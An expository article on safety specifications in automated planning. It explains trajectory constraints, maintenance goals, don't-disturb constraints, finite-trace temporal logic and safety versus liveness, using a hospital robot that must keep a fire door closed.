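# Maintenance goals and state-trajectory constraints as safety specifications in automated planning

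## Why a goal about the final state is not enough

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner takes a description of a starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a situation where the goal holds. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and the wish to give a wheeled robot, Shakey, some autonomy. Its applications now include freight logistics, a NASA deep-space mission and video games.

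In a standard planning problem, the goal describes only the final state. State-trajectory constraints describe what must hold on the way there. An ordinary goal requires the agent to reach a condition once, whereas a maintenance goal requires the agent to keep the condition true or restore it when it fails. Researchers use trajectory constraints and maintenance goals as safety specifications, which state precisely what a plan may not do so that a program can check for violations.

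### The classical model

A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions. Carrying it out produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states from the first through the last. A goal is a condition on states. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the agent performs it and the last state satisfies the goal.

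A hospital robot must bring a package from a depot to a ward. The package is already on board, so a state only needs to record where the robot is and whether a fire door between the depot and the ward is open. The robot can open the fire door and go through it, which takes two actions, or go around through a loading bay, a yard and a side entrance, which takes four moves. The hospital wants the fire door to stay closed.

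A common notation for such problems is STRIPS, named after the planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 and used on Shakey. A STRIPS state is the set of facts true at that moment, and every fact outside the set counts as false. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, write a problem as ⟨F, I, A, G⟩, where F is the set of all facts, I the facts true at the start, A the actions and G the facts that the goal requires. Each action *a* comes with three sets: its preconditions Pre(*a*), the facts it makes true, Add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, Del(*a*). If Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, performing *a* in state *s* produces the state

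(*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*),

and otherwise the agent cannot perform *a* in *s* at all. The robot starts in {at-depot, door-closed}. The action *open door* has the preconditions at-depot and door-closed, adds door-open and deletes door-closed, so it leads to {at-depot, door-open}. Now the preconditions of *go through* hold, and that action leads to {at-ward, door-open}. The goal is G = {at-ward}, and the plan has reached it.

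Classical planning makes strong assumptions. Aiello and Georgievski list seven, of which three matter most for safety: the planner knows the initial state completely, every action is deterministic, with exactly one outcome in any given state, and only the agent changes the world. (The others are that there are finitely many states, a goal is either met or not, a plan is an ordered sequence, and the model has no explicit time.) Together, the three mean that a plan fixes a single trajectory. A program can compute every state on it before the agent acts, so a requirement about the trajectory is as easy to check as one about the final state, provided that somebody has stated it.

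### Two routes to the ward

These are the trajectories of the two plans, state by state.

| State | Through the fire door | Through the yard |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | robot in depot, door closed | robot in depot, door closed |
| *s*₁ | robot in depot, **door open** | robot in loading bay, door closed |
| *s*₂ | robot in ward, **door open** | robot in yard, door closed |
| *s*₃ | | robot at side entrance, door closed |
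| *s*₄ | | robot in ward, door closed |

Both plans are valid because each ends with the robot in the ward, which is all the goal requires. A planner that returns the first plan it finds might return either, but a planner that looks for the shortest plan will return the plan that opens the fire door. Improving the planner's ability to minimise the number of actions therefore makes it more likely to choose the forbidden route.

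Textbook examples have the same gap. Aiello and Georgievski illustrate the state model with a person who must leave home with the keys. Two states satisfy their goal, one with the front door locked and one with it open. Their plan of getting the keys, opening the door and leaving is therefore correct, even though it leaves the front door open.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), the best-known statement of the problem, describes a construction robot that is told to fill a pothole. It does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In a second example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it deletes irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. Both agents achieve their goals, but Weld and Etzioni conclude that some ways of carrying out an order are worse than others, and that an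 agent should sometimes not carry it out at all. A planner with only a final-state goal has no basis for refusing, because it looks for any plan that reaches the goal and returns one if it can.

A longer goal, such as "pothole filled and highway clear", would have caught both failures, since the steamroller is still on the road in the final state and the files are still missing. But a goal that ruled out side effects in general would have to contain far more. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change to the state that the plan brings about and the goal did not prescribe, and a large model allows a great many of those. They suggest that planning research has overlooked the problem because people build most models by hand for one task, often without even the symbols that would represent the damage. Checking the candidate plans by hand is not feasible either. Aiello and Georgievski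 calculate that in a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the single action of loading a container has 45 million possible instances, so whatever rules out a bad plan has to be in the problem that the planner receives.

The reply fails even if the hospital remembers the door and changes the goal to {at-ward, door-closed}. Suppose the robot can close the door from either side. The three-action plan *open door*, *go through*, *close door* then satisfies the goal and is still shorter than the four-move plan through the yard. No addition to the goal can exclude it without also excluding the yard plan, because the two plans differ only in their intermediate states and both end with the robot in the ward and the door closed. The count of side effects that Klassen and colleagues propose has the same limit because it compares only the states before and after the plan,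 so a door that the robot opens and then shuts adds nothing to the count.

So the requirement has to apply to the trajectory. In *Maintainability*, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) regard this as the normal case and argue that most agents have states to avoid and conditions to maintain, in addition to, or even instead of, a state to reach.

### Statements about a sequence of states

The usual language for such requirements is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, used it to give a planner advice about where to search, but the same formulas can express what a plan must respect. LTL adds four operators to ordinary logic. The three-action plan has a trajectory of four states on which to try them:

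*s*₀: depot, closed → *s*₁: depot, open → *s*₂: ward, open → *s*₃: ward, closed

| Formula | Holds in a state if | Example, judged from *s*₀ |
|---|---|---|
| next *f* (○*f*) | *f* holds in the following state | "next, the door is open" is true, because of *s*₁ |
| always *f* (□*f*) | *f* holds now and in every later state | "always, the door is closed" is false, because of *s*₁ and *s*₂ |
| eventually *f* (◇*f*) | *f* holds now or in some later state | "eventually, the robot is in the ward" is true, because of *s*₂ |
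| *f* until *g* (*f* U *g*) | *g* holds now or later, and *f* holds in every state before that | "the robot is in the depot until it is in the ward" is true |

"*f* until *g*" requires *g* to become true at some point, and it does not constrain *f* from that moment on. "The door is closed until the robot is in the ward" is false on this trajectory because the door is already open in *s*₁, while the robot is still in the depot. The formula is true on the yard trajectory, and it would remain true if the robot opened the door after arriving.

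The truth of a formula also depends on the state from which one reads it. "Always, the door is closed" is false in *s*₀ but true in *s*₃, where the door is closed and nothing further happens. To say that a whole trajectory satisfies a formula means that the formula holds in its first state. (Bacchus and Kabanza define the operators on sequences of worlds that continue, whereas a plan stops, and this makes a difference to what "next" means in the last state.)

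Two of the operators can be defined using others. "Eventually *f*" means "true until *f*", and "always *f*" means "not eventually not *f*". Most of the logic's power comes from nesting the operators. The formula □(door-open → ○door-closed) requires that whenever the door is open, it is closed in the very next state. The three-action plan violates this formula because the door is open in both *s*₁ and *s*₂. Any plan that takes the robot through the door would also violate it, because the door has to be open before the robot passes and is still open just after. The hospital's actual requirement is simpler. The plan must satisfy □door-closed and end in a state where the robot is in the ward. Of the three plans, only the one through the yard does both.

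Planning researchers write their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which most planners accept as input. Drew McDermott developed it with the committee of the 1998 planning competition. Its first version included safety constraints, but the subset for the 2000 competition left out many features that the competition had not used, including safety constraints, according to *PDDL papers*, a list on the website of ICAPS, the field's main conference.

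### Four demands that sound alike

People use sentences like "The door must stay closed" to make at least four different demands. The differences become clear if the door is already open when the robot receives its order. The table gives the shortest plan that each demand permits, assuming that only the robot touches the door.

| Demand | Door closed at the start | Door open at the start |
|---|---|---|
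| Keep it closed in every state | through the yard (4 actions) | no plan |
| Do not make matters worse | through the yard (4) | go through (1) |
| Restore it by the end | open, go through, close (3) | go through (1) |
| Repair it whenever it fails | open, go through, close (3) | go through, close (2) |

The strictest demand is that a condition stay true throughout the plan. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues formalize this by requiring the condition to avoid to be false in the initial state and after each action. Because the initial state counts, if a porter left the fire door open before the robot started, no plan can comply.

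Under a demand not to make matters worse, the agent is responsible only for what it does itself. Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* constraint is such a demand. It forbids the agent to make false any condition that was true at the start. In their example, the agent must not make a read-protected file readable, but it need not protect a file that was readable when it began. If the door is closed at the start, this demand and the strict demand permit the same plans, which is probably why people rarely distinguish them.

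A requirement to restore a condition by the end lets the agent violate it temporarily. Weld and Etzioni's examples include hanging up telephones, closing drawers and recompressing files that the agent had to unpack. Here too, the agent need not tidy what was already untidy when it started. This requirement suits the pothole case, because a robot can hardly mend a road without putting a steamroller on it, and a rule that the highway must be clear in every state would forbid the repair itself. The deleted files need one of the stricter requirements, because the agent cannot recover them afterwards. Restoring the condition by the end is too weak for a fire door, since a fire may break out while the door is open.

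Many authors use "maintenance" to mean repairing a condition whenever it fails, which is a different kind of requirement from keeping it true throughout. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues object to translating "maintain *f*" as "always *f*", because maintenance presupposes that *f* sometimes fails and that someone restores it. One of their examples is a customer service department that tries to keep its inbox empty while new requests keep arriving, and that hasn't failed just because a message comes in. If only the robot causes change, it only has to clean up its own disturbances and whatever was wrong at the start. The requirement is much harder to meet when a nurse may prop the door open at any time. The right moment to close it can't be fixed in advance, so instead of a set sequence of actions the robot needs a control, a rule that specifies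 which action to take in each state, including those in which the door is open.

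## Don't-disturb constraints and how a planner enforces them

Weld and Etzioni's don't-disturb constraint is defined relative to the initial state, so a robot that finds the fire door open can still comply. It is a hard constraint, so every valid plan must satisfy it.

### The definition

The user writes dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a logical sentence that may contain variables. If *C* is closed(*d*), with *d* standing for any door, then closed(fire door) and closed(ward door) are two instances of *C*, and the constraint applies to each separately. Let *W*₀ describe the initial state and *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*-th action. A sequence of *n* actions satisfies the constraint if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution θ of objects for the variables,

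if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ,

where *C*θ is the resulting instance and ⊨ means that the description makes it true. If a plan leaves the order of some actions open, every order that it permits must pass this test.

Suppose the fire door starts open and the ward door starts closed. The table compares the constraint with "always closed" and with a more lenient version that ignores the initial state.

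| What the robot does to the doors | dont-disturb(closed(*d*)) | Both closed in every state | Both closed in every state after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves both alone | satisfied | violated | violated |
| closes the fire door at once | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| closes the fire door, then opens it again | satisfied | violated | violated |
| opens the ward door, then closes it again | violated | violated | violated |

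The robot need not repair the fire door, since that instance was already false when it arrived. If it closes the door anyway, the robot may reopen it later, because the definition compares states only with *W*₀, not with the best state reached since. The ward door is protected throughout, so even a brief opening counts as a violation.

Weld and Etzioni also explain the constraint informally, as a requirement that no action make *C* false. This is slightly stronger than their definition, because a robot that closes the fire door and then reopens it makes closed(fire door) false but still satisfies the formal condition. The informal version is probably the better rule for a fire door, but it would hinder a robot that has to open a cupboard twice during a job.

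### Why the constraints cannot contradict one another

Several people may give the same robot conflicting instructions. Suppose one rule says every door on the ground floor must always be closed, and another says every emergency exit must always be open. If there is an emergency exit on the ground floor, no state satisfies both rules. The robot can satisfy both if they are don't-disturb constraints. If the exit is open at the start, only the second rule applies to it, and the robot must leave it open. If the exit is closed at the start, only the first rule applies, and the robot must leave it closed.

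The same reasoning applies to any set of such constraints. Each protects only instances that hold in the initial state, so all the protected instances can be true together, and a robot that does nothing keeps them true.

Ordinary behavioural constraints, which require a condition to hold over some stretch of time, have to be checked for compatibility. Weld and Etzioni point out that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. Their constraints are sentences of first-order logic, which can express claims about all objects or some object without listing them. Deciding whether "always *C*" and "always *D*" can both hold includes deciding whether any state satisfies both *C* and *D*. That is the satisfiability problem of first-order logic, which is known to be undecidable. In a hospital model with a fixed list of doors, a program could in principle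 try every state, so the problem is decidable there, though the conflict over the ground-floor exit would remain.

Their illustration of the point does not quite work. They offer dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)) as a legal constraint that forbids the agent to change the truth value of any instance of *P*. But a dont-disturb constraint by definition protects only what holds in the initial state, and a contradiction never holds, so this constraint protects nothing. Preventing any change to *P* takes two constraints, dont-disturb(*P*(*x*)) and dont-disturb(¬*P*(*x*)), which are consistent with each other, as the general argument implies.

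The constraints are consistent because they only preserve conditions that already hold, so dont-disturb(closed(*d*)) doesn't protect a hospital in which every fire door happens to be open at the start. The argument also doesn't show that the constraints are compatible with the goal, since a robot that satisfies them by doing nothing delivers no packages.

### Checking an action before it enters the plan

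Weld and Etzioni describe their check for a partial-order planner, which keeps an unfinished plan made up of a set of actions ordered only as much as has been necessary so far. The planner picks a condition that nothing in the plan yet supplies, either part of the goal or a precondition of an action already in the plan, and finds an action to supply it, adding a new one if necessary. If another action could destroy that condition before the plan uses it, the planner moves the other action earlier or later.

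Since the order of actions is still open, the planner often does not know the full state in which a new action will take place, so it works out the conditions under which the action would break a constraint. For each effect *E* of the action and each constraint dont-disturb(*C*), it calls a function named *violation*, which returns such a condition. If an action makes *P* false and the constraint protects *P* ∨ *Q* ("*P* or *Q*"), the function returns ¬*Q*, because the action breaks the constraint only when *Q* is also false. If the constraint protects *P* alone, the function returns "true", because the action is certain to break it. If the effect is unrelated to the constraint, the function returns "false" and the planner may add the action.

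Any answer other than "false" obliges the planner to choose one of four repairs. The deleted files show how they differ. The user wants disk use below 90 per cent and has also given the constraint

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(*f*) ∨ is-file(*f*)),

which protects every *f* that is on tape, on disk or both. The planner considers the command *rm paper.tex*, which deletes a document. Its effect is ¬is-file(paper.tex), so *violation* returns ¬written-to-tape(paper.tex): the command does harm if the document is not on tape.

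The planner can *disavow* the problem if the effect was already true in the initial state. It cannot do so here because paper.tex existed when the user gave the order. If the agent had created the file itself as temporary storage, it could delete it without further steps.

The planner can *confront* the problem if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition *S*. It adds ¬*S* as a subgoal that must be true when the action takes place, which prevents the effect. The planner can't do this with the command *rm paper.tex*, which deletes the file unconditionally. But if the command deleted every unlocked file in a folder, the planner could lock paper.tex first and still use the command to remove the rest.

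*Evading* means ensuring that the condition returned by *violation* is false after the action. Here, paper.tex must be on tape after the deletion. The planner works backwards through the action to find what must hold beforehand, a step called regression. Deleting a file does not alter the tape, so paper.tex must be on tape before the deletion. The planner makes this a subgoal and adds an action to achieve it, so the resulting plan is to archive paper.tex and then delete it.

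If the planner does not use any of these repairs, it must *refuse* the action and backtrack to find another way to free disk space, perhaps by deleting a file that is already on tape. Refusing an action is routine during search, and the agent turns down the whole task only if no safe plan remains. For *rm paper.tex*, the planner must therefore either evade or refuse.

The rule for disavowing has a gap when a constraint contains "or". Suppose the tape is blank at the start and the user also wants it blank at the end. The planner could archive paper.tex, delete it from the disk and then erase the tape. Erasing makes written-to-tape(paper.tex) false, but that fact was also false in the initial state, so the rule as worded lets the planner add the action. The document is then gone from both places, which violates the definition because the instance of *C* for paper.tex held at the start, when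 the file was on disk, but not at the end.

The planner can close this gap by checking whether the protected instance was false at the start, instead of whether the effect was already true. Weld and Etzioni use this test in their procedure for restore constraints, which are weaker because they only have to hold when the plan is finished. With this test, the planner could not disavow the erasure. It would have to ensure that the file was back on disk or leave the tape unerased.

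### What the checks cost

Each call to *violation* takes O(*ec*) time, or time at most proportional to *e* times *c*. The number of elementary facts that the action makes true or false is *e*, and *c* is the number of such facts, negated or not, in the constraint after the planner has rewritten it as a conjunction of "or" clauses. For *rm paper.tex* and the tape constraint, *e* is 1 and *c* is 2. The rewriting can make a complicated constraint much longer, but typical safety rules are short. The planner calls *violation* only when it adds an action.

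Of the repairs, refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state. The time for confronting depends on the length of the condition *S*, and the time for evading depends on how much computation regression requires.

The check is less exact when the planner has not yet decided which object an action will affect. A partial-order planner may add "delete some file" and choose the file later. Weld and Etzioni note that *violation* may then return a condition that is stricter than necessary. Plans remain safe, but the planner may miss a safe plan. They believe that fixing this would make *violation* take exponential time in the worst case.

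Checking the constraints adds little time to each planning step, but the number of steps is much harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer options to try, which can speed up the search. It can also rule out the short plans, so that the planner has to search much deeper for a safe one. Confronting and evading add subgoals, each of which may require further actions. Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner may not halt. If no safe plan exists, a planner with no limit on plan length may keep adding actions forever.

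The check catches only actions that break the constraint themselves. A harmless action may still lead to a state from which every route to the goal breaks it, and the planner detects this only after trying those routes. Steinmetz and colleagues address this problem for avoid conditions, which must be false throughout a plan. Their planner learns from failed searches which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition, and it uses simplified models of the problem to identify such states in advance. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than merely discarding states in which the condition holds, and often better than translating the problem into one without the constraint before the search.

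Their methods can also handle don't-disturb constraints. If the initial state is known and there are finitely many objects, a program can list every instance of *C* that holds at the start. The condition to avoid is then "at least one instance on this list is false".

### The same constraint in temporal logic

Weld and Etzioni considered using a general temporal logic and having the agent prove, before each action, that the action would do no harm. They rejected the idea as computationally intractable, and they judged the existing planners that accepted goals about periods of time too inefficient. Two years later, in 1996, Bacchus and Kabanza presented a planner for goals in temporal logic and expressed the don't-disturb constraint in a single formula:

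∀*x* (*C*(*x*) → □*C*(*x*)).

The formula means that for every *x*, if *C*(*x*) holds now, then *C*(*x*) always holds. "Now" is the initial state, so the formula is equivalent to the 1994 definition. If *C*(*x*) is false in the initial state, the formula does not constrain that instance.

In their prose, Bacchus and Kabanza describe the requirement as one under which no instance of *C* changes its truth value, which is stronger than the formula. A robot that closes an open fire door changes the truth value of closed(fire door) from false to true. The prose forbids this and the formula allows it. Three similar descriptions of the constraint thus correspond to three different formulas:

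| Requirement | Formula | Close an open fire door | Close it, then reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What held at the start keeps holding | ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) → □*C*(*x*)) | allowed | allowed |
| No action makes an instance false | □∀*x* (*C*(*x*) → □*C*(*x*)) | allowed | forbidden |
| No instance changes truth value | ∀*x* ((*C*(*x*) → □*C*(*x*)) ∧ (¬*C*(*x*) → □¬*C*(*x*))) | forbidden | forbidden |

The last requirement would stop a robot from shutting a fire door that someone had left open, even though a safety officer would want it shut.

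### Protecting everything instead of something in particular

Somebody has to specify *C*, whichever formula the user chooses. More recent work on side effects tries to avoid this requirement by treating every change as undesirable. Klassen and colleagues, whose paper does not cite the 1994 work, minimise the changes that remain at the end of a plan. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, weigh the number of such changes against the cost of the plan's actions.

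One of their two methods also penalizes changes made during the plan. It raises the cost of each action by a weight ω for every fact the action adds that was absent from the initial state, and for every fact it deletes that was present there. The penalty for deletions resembles a don't-disturb check on single facts, but it discourages deletions instead of forbidding them. Pozanco and colleagues consider it an inaccuracy that the method can count a change that the plan later undoes. For a fire door, this seems to be an advantage, because the method penalizes opening the door even if the robot closes it afterwards.

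Charging a weight ω for each change is not enough to keep the fire door shut. Suppose the door starts closed and every action costs 1. The model has one fact for each place the robot can be, and one each for "door open" and "door closed". Opening the door, going through and closing it again makes four chargeable changes, two for the door and two for the robot's position, so the plan costs 3 + 4ω. The route through the yard takes four moves and makes five chargeable changes, because the robot's presence in the loading bay, in the yard and at the side entrance each counts as a new fact, so it costs 4 + 5ω. The plan that opens the door has the lower cost whatever the weight, but dont-disturb(door-closed) rules it out at the first action.

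## Safety and liveness when a plan comes to an end

A safety property requires that something bad never happen, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happen. Leslie Lamport described the distinction in 1977, in work on concurrent programs. The rule □door-closed is a safety property. A plan whose first action opens the fire door violates it, and no later action can undo the violation. The requirement that the robot eventually reach the ward is a liveness property. A plan that has not yet brought the robot to the ward has not violated it, because a later action may still take it there.

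Computer scientists defined safety and liveness for programs that may run forever, so the definitions apply to infinite sequences of states. Plans end, and some requirements that count as safety properties for infinite sequences no longer do when a sequence can end early.

### Sequences that never end

Lamport's descriptions were informal. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as the set of infinite sequences of states that satisfy a requirement. Let *S*\* be the set of finite sequences of states, *S*^ω the set of infinite ones, and σᵢ the first *i* states of a sequence σ.

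- *P* is a safety property if, for every σ in *S*^ω that is not in *P*, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ is not in *P* for any β in *S*^ω.
- *P* is a liveness property if, for every α in *S*\*, there is a β in *S*^ω such that αβ is in *P*.

A finite sequence like σᵢ, which no continuation can bring back into *P*, is a bad prefix. "Always, the door is closed" is a safety property, because the first state with an open door completes a bad prefix. "Eventually, the robot is in the ward" is a liveness property and has no bad prefixes, because the robot could be in the ward in the next state, whatever the earlier states were. The definitions cover all sequences of states, including those that no action could produce, so this is still a liveness property even though a robot locked in the depot may have no way to satisfy it.

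Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The door is closed until the robot is in the ward" combines a safety property (the door does not open before the robot arrives) with a liveness property (the robot arrives). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They use topology, but the result can also be proved without it. Given any *P*, let *Q* contain every sequence that has no bad prefix for *P*, and let *L* contain every sequence that is in *P* or outside *Q*. *Q* is a safety property that contains *P*, and the sequences in both *Q* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in *L*. If some continuation of α is in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. If none is, α is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside *Q* and therefore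 in *L*.

### Temporal logic for sequences that end

A planning agent receives a goal, works out a plan, carries it out and starts again, and *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) gives this cycle as the reason for stating goals over finite sequences. The usual language for them is LTLf, which has the same formulas as LTL. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), define when a formula holds at position *i* of a sequence π with states π₀ to πₙ:

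- π, *i* ⊨ *p* if the fact *p* is true in πᵢ;
- π, *i* ⊨ ¬*f* if *f* does not hold at *i*, and π, *i* ⊨ *f* ∧ *g* if both *f* and *g* do;
- π, *i* ⊨ ○*f* if *i* < *n* and π, *i*+1 ⊨ *f*;
- π, *i* ⊨ *f* U *g* if there is a *j* with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n* such that π, *j* ⊨ *g*, and π, *k* ⊨ *f* for every *k* with *i* ≤ *k* < *j*.

"Eventually" and "always" keep their definitions in terms of "until", and both now look no further than the last state.

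The condition *i* < *n* makes ○ a strong next, so ○*f* is false in the last state, whatever *f* is. The weak next, ●*f*, is short for ¬○¬*f*. It holds if the next state satisfies *f* or if there is no next state. On infinite sequences the two operators mean the same thing.

A plan whose only action is *open door* violates the rule □(door-open → ○door-closed), because no later state exists in which the door could be closed. If the weak next (●) replaces the strong next (○), the plan complies, although it leaves the door open. The strong next is the better choice here, but it can also forbid too much. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) identifies such a case in Declare, a language for describing business processes. One of Declare's standard rules was supposed to stop task *b* from coming directly after task *a*, but its formula used the strong next,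 so on a finite sequence it also forbade *a* as the last task. The paper replaces the strong next with the weak next.

The meaning of "always eventually *p*" changes more drastically. On an infinite sequence, □◇*p* means that *p* holds infinitely often, which suits a robot that must keep returning to its charger. On a finite sequence, it means only that *p* holds in the last state. The formula requires ◇*p* to hold in every state, including the last, and no state follows the last, so *p* must hold there. Conversely, if *p* holds in the last state, ◇*p* holds in every state. By similar reasoning, ◇□*p*, "eventually always *p*", also means only that *p* holds in the last state.

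Adding a condition between □ and ◇ can keep a formula from reducing to a goal about the final state. For example, □(alarm → ◇door-closed) requires the door to be closed at the time of each alarm or at some point after it. But □(door-open → ◇door-closed) is still equivalent to an ordinary final-state goal, because a plan satisfies it exactly when the plan ends with the door closed. The same formula requires more than that when the robot must act indefinitely in a world that others can change.

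### Repeating the last state

Another convention turns a finite trajectory into an infinite one by repeating its last state forever. Alpern and Schneider represent terminating programs this way. According to *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum, 2010), this has been the most common reading in planning since the work of Bacchus and Kabanza. It fits the classical assumption that only the plan's actions change the world, and it allows ordinary LTL to be used without new rules.

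The conventions can give different results for formulas with "next". Suppose the door is closed and the robot does nothing, so the trajectory has one state.

| Formula | LTLf | Last state repeats |
|---|---|---|
| ○door-closed | false | true |
| ●door-open | true | false |
| □door-closed | true | true |

Every equivalence of ordinary LTL still holds when the last state repeats forever, but some fail in LTLf. For example, ¬○*f* and ○¬*f* are equivalent on infinite sequences, but in the last state of a finite sequence, ¬○*f* is true and ○¬*f* is false.

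Bauer and Haslum prove that the two conventions agree on every formula that contains neither "next" operator. The only case to check is *f* U *g*. If *g* holds in any repeated copy of the last state, it already holds in the first copy, which is the real last state, so the repetition adds no new way to satisfy the formula. So □◇*p* also means "*p* holds in the last state" when the last state is repeated.

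In some work on business processes, every fact instead becomes false once the sequence ends. De Giacomo and colleagues show that this is harmless for most PDDL3 constraints, as long as their conditions require at least one fact to be true. The exception is "always". Under this convention, □door-closed would fail for every plan because door-closed becomes false after the end.

### Safety as closure under prefixes

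*A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (Fusco and Aldini, 2025) uses definitions of safety and liveness for finite sequences that need no infinite continuations. A set *P* of finite sequences is a safety property if it is closed under prefixes, meaning that every initial part of a sequence in *P* is also in *P*. *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence has an extension in *P*. In planning, a prefix is the trajectory that results if the robot stops early. It always includes the initial state, so the empty sequence does not arise here.

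A property *P* is closed under prefixes exactly when violations are final, meaning that no extension of a violating sequence is in *P*. Suppose *P* is closed under prefixes and *w* violates it. If some extension of *w* were in *P*, then its prefix *w* would be in *P* too, a contradiction. Conversely, if no extension of a violating sequence is in *P*, then every prefix of a sequence in *P* is also in *P*. The proof that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property carries over too.

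By this test, □(door-open → ●door-closed) is a safety property and □(door-open → ○door-closed) is not, even though the second formula protects the hospital better. The sequence closed, open, closed satisfies the second formula, which uses the strong next, but without its last state the sequence ends with the door open and violates the formula.

### Which PDDL3 operators express safety

*Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) proposed PDDL3, a version of the planning language PDDL, for a planning competition. Five of PDDL3's operators concern only the order of states. In the table, φ and ψ are conditions on a single state.

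| Constraint | Requirement | Safety? | Proof or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds in every state | yes | The states of a prefix all belong to the full trajectory, so φ holds in each. |
| at-most-once φ | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch | yes | Cutting off the end can shorten the stretch or remove it, but cannot split it in two. |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ holds in a state, ψ held in an earlier one | yes | A prefix that includes the φ state also includes everything before it. |
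| sometime φ | φ holds in at least one state | no | If φ holds only in the last state, the trajectory without that state violates the constraint. |
| sometime-after φ ψ | if φ holds in a state, ψ holds then or later | no | A state with φ alone, followed by one with ψ, complies. The first state by itself does not. |

"Sometime" and "sometime-after" are liveness properties as long as the condition they require is possible, because adding one more state can always satisfy them. Fusco and Aldini illustrate the same contrast with a client and a server. "The server never responds before the client has sent a request" is a safety property, and "every request eventually gets a response" is a liveness property.

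*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same division on practical grounds. It identifies "always", "at-most-once" and "sometime-before" as the constraints a planner can check on any unfinished plan, since no later action can repair a violation.

A small change in how a constraint is written can stop it from being a safety property. Gerevini and Long say that "at-most-once φ" is equivalent to □(φ → (φ U □¬φ)), but "until" requires φ to stop holding at some point. A plan that opens the door once and ends with it open satisfies their definition of "at-most-once" but violates this formula. Bauer and Haslum use the weak until, *f* W *g*, which also holds if *f* stays true to the end and *g* never holds. Weak until matches the definition and keeps the constraint a safety property.

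### Deadlines

PDDL3 expresses a deadline as "within *t* φ", which requires φ to hold in some state no later than time *t*. If the plan has no explicit times, *t* counts happenings, the points at which one or more actions change the state. If the robot must be in the ward within four happenings, the route through the yard complies, because the robot arrives in *s*₄.

On infinite sequences with one happening per step, the deadline is a safety property, because any sequence that misses it has a bad prefix ending at *s*₄. On finite sequences, the deadline is not closed under prefixes, because a plan can stop before the deadline passes. If the robot stops in the yard, the trajectory *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ contains no state in the ward and so violates the constraint, yet it is a prefix of a trajectory that complies. Making the shorter trajectory infinite by repeating its last state doesn't make it comply,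 since the robot would stay in the yard forever.

The deadline is not a liveness property either, because a robot that reaches *s*₄ without having visited the ward can no longer meet it. By the intersection theorem, the deadline must therefore combine a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is that the trajectory does not reach *s*₄ unless the robot has been in the ward by then. The liveness property is that the robot is in the ward at some point. A planner can check the safety property after every action and the liveness property when the plan is complete.

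### Recognising and constructing safety formulas

Proving each constraint separately is practical for five constraints, but users can write any formula. For infinite sequences, a formula's form can be enough to show that it is a safety formula. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) describes a standard class of safety formulas in which "not" appears only directly before basic facts and the only temporal operators are next, always, weak until and a related operator called release. The same rule works for finite sequences if every "next" is weak, because removing later states then cannot make a true formula false. This test can miss some safety formulas, since a formula outside the class may be equivalent to one inside it.

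Another approach turns any LTLf formula into a safety property by requiring every prefix to satisfy it. Zhu and De Giacomo (2023), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, use this reading for rules about how a robot's surroundings behave, and the ordinary reading for the robot's tasks. They cite a proof that LTLf under this reading can express every safety property expressible in LTL. The reading can change a formula's meaning considerably. For example, "the door is closed in the last state" means that the door is always closed, and "eventually, the robot is in the ward" means that the robot starts there, because the shortest prefix is the initial state alone. If instead at least one prefix has to satisfy the formula, the result is a reachability property. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) notes that the complement of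 a reachability property is a safety property.

Checking every prefix can take a lot of computation. A program can do it with an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the trajectory one state at a time. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves that for some formulas the size of this automaton must grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length *n*, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

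Formulas about the past can require less computation. Rosu (2007) showed in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that every safety property can be written as "always, a certain condition on the past holds". For example, "sometime-before φ ψ" means that whenever φ holds, ψ has held earlier, and a program can check this by remembering only whether ψ has held yet. Pure-past temporal logic uses only operators that look backward, and a plan satisfies a formula if the formula holds in the plan's last state. The hospital's whole requirement becomes "the robot is in the ward, and the door has been closed in every state so far".

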